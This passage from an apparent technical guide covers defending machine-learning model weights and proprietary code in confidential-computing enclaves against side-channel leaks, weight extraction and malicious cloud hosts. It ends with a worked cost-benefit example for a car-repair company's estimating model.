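| TensorFlow Lite | Safe | Leaks | Safe | Safe |
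| TensorFlow on the main processor | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| PyTorch | Safe | Not applicable | Leaks | Safe with vector instructions |

The result for TensorFlow's exponential needs rechecking because Spielman and colleagues also say that it calls the standard C library's exponential function, which they describe as highly dependent on its input.

PyTorch picks which version of softmax to run based on the instructions the processor supports. In an SGX enclave, that information normally comes from the host, which could misreport it to make the program use the leaky version. An owner should instead choose the version when building the program.

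The study does not measure how much safe functions slow a program, but the slowdown is probably small, because developers adopted the vector versions for speed. The safety is therefore accidental, and a new compiler or library version could remove it, so the owner should inspect the compiled program after each update.

Spielman and colleagues also discuss limiting the range of inputs and storing numbers at lower precision. Both would hinder their fast search but still allow a slower one that recovers part of the weights. AEX-Notify would stop the host from counting instructions exactly, but the host could still see which memory pages the enclave visits.

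If the whole model runs on a protected GPU, the host should not be able to tell from the CPU's page tables which path an activation function takes. The owner needs to check for this leak only in the steps that remain on the CPU, such as preparing the input.

### Hardware settings to require

On AMD machines, the owner can also require settings that close particular leaks. One such leak is repeated ciphertext, which lets the hypervisor see that a value has returned to the same address. Constant-time code is especially exposed because it often writes to the same address whatever the secret is, and the hypervisor can check whether the ciphertext changed.

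Ciphertext hiding closes this leak. Asad and colleagues explain that the owner can require it in the virtual machine's launch policy and confirm it in the attestation report, but they give no figure for its overhead. On older chips, the owner has to vary the stored values in software. In *Obelix*, this protection doubled the memory needed for data and increased the running time of AES by 13% and of RSA by 73%.

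Ciphertext hiding does not affect single-stepping or page tracking. It also does not stop TEE.fail or Mior.

Current AMD firmware checks at start-up that no two addresses lead to the same physical memory, because an attacker could use such a pair to get around the ownership table. The attestation report shows whether the check finished, so the policy can require it. On TDX, the owner can request cryptographic memory integrity, but this does not stop DDRop from forging measurements.

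Newer AMD chips can also hide a virtual machine's performance counters from the hypervisor, which would help protect native code. But according to Asad and colleagues, attestation does not directly cover this feature, so the owner must trust the cloud company or run their own tests.

### Operational measures

Several countermeasures take little computing time. One is refusing keys to machines with outdated firmware, which blocks most published software attacks but causes an occasional interruption when a provider is late with an update.

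Limiting queries slows the theft of weights. The first layer of the network that Spielman and colleagues attacked had 1,200 weights and biases, so at 20 queries per weight or bias, an attacker would need about 24,000 queries. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, the attack would take 24 days. Under the same limit, an attack on a first layer with a million weights would take about 55 years.

The query limit has to be outside the host's control, because an enclave that counts queries in its own memory loses its count when the host restarts it. The owner's server could issue a signed ticket for each query, which adds a short delay. A host posing as several customers would get an allowance for each, so the owner also needs some way to check who the customers are.

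To defend against physical attacks, the owner of the code or model has to choose a data centre that guards its racks. Attestation cannot show whether a data centre does this, so the owner has to rely on contracts and audits, and accept attestation reports only from chips known to be at the chosen site. This leaves fewer locations and providers to choose from.

If each site and each release has its own key, a stolen key opens only one copy. Changing keys does not protect weights that have already leaked.

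Sending each site only the code and weights it uses also helps. This matters most for interpreted code, because the host can learn about functions while the runtime loads them, even if they never run.

### A worked example

The car-repair company rents a cloud machine to run its model. Suppose an estimate takes 500 milliseconds without protection, and the company will accept at most 600. It has to protect the weights and its method for combining photographs, and it has accepted the risk from a lone technician.

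Its GPU figure comes from the worst result for modified software on one GPU, a 6.5% drop in output, which means each estimate takes about 7% longer. That test used a language model on an Intel server, so the company should repeat it with its own model.

| Measure | Added time per estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the method from Python in a compiled language and send native code | None, and probably a saving | Adopt |
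| Confidential virtual machine and GPU, with modified software | About 35 milliseconds | Adopt |
| Require ciphertext hiding and the start-up memory check | No published figure | Adopt after testing |
| Constant-path functions for steps on the main processor | Probably very little | Adopt |
| Signed tickets and query limits | One short exchange with the company's server | Adopt |
| Obelix for the secret part of the method | 32 to 88 milliseconds | Leave out |
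| AEX-Notify and TLBlur | Not applicable | Unavailable, since the GPU needs a confidential virtual machine |

The range for *Obelix* assumes that the secret part takes 20 microseconds without *Obelix* and slows down as much as AES at best and ChaCha20 at worst. Adding the GPU's 35 milliseconds would bring the total to 67 milliseconds at best and 123 at worst, so *Obelix* might exceed the budget. The company would also have to maintain a research compiler to protect a method that rivals may match in a year or two. The company puts its effort into the compiled version instead and keeps about 65 milliseconds in reserve for the measures without published figures.

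These leaks remain:

- The host can see which pages the method visits and how often it repeats each step, so an expert might work out its general structure.
- The host can see when the virtual machine sends commands to the GPU, and the approximate size of some transfers.
- A host that defeats SEV-SNP's memory protection or forges its attestation gets the weights and the method. On a Zen 5 machine, this includes a host that uses Mior, until the provider installs AMD's update.
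- A technician who attaches a device to the memory connection could get the same.
- Insurers can train an imitation on the estimates they pay for, and the query limit only slows them down.
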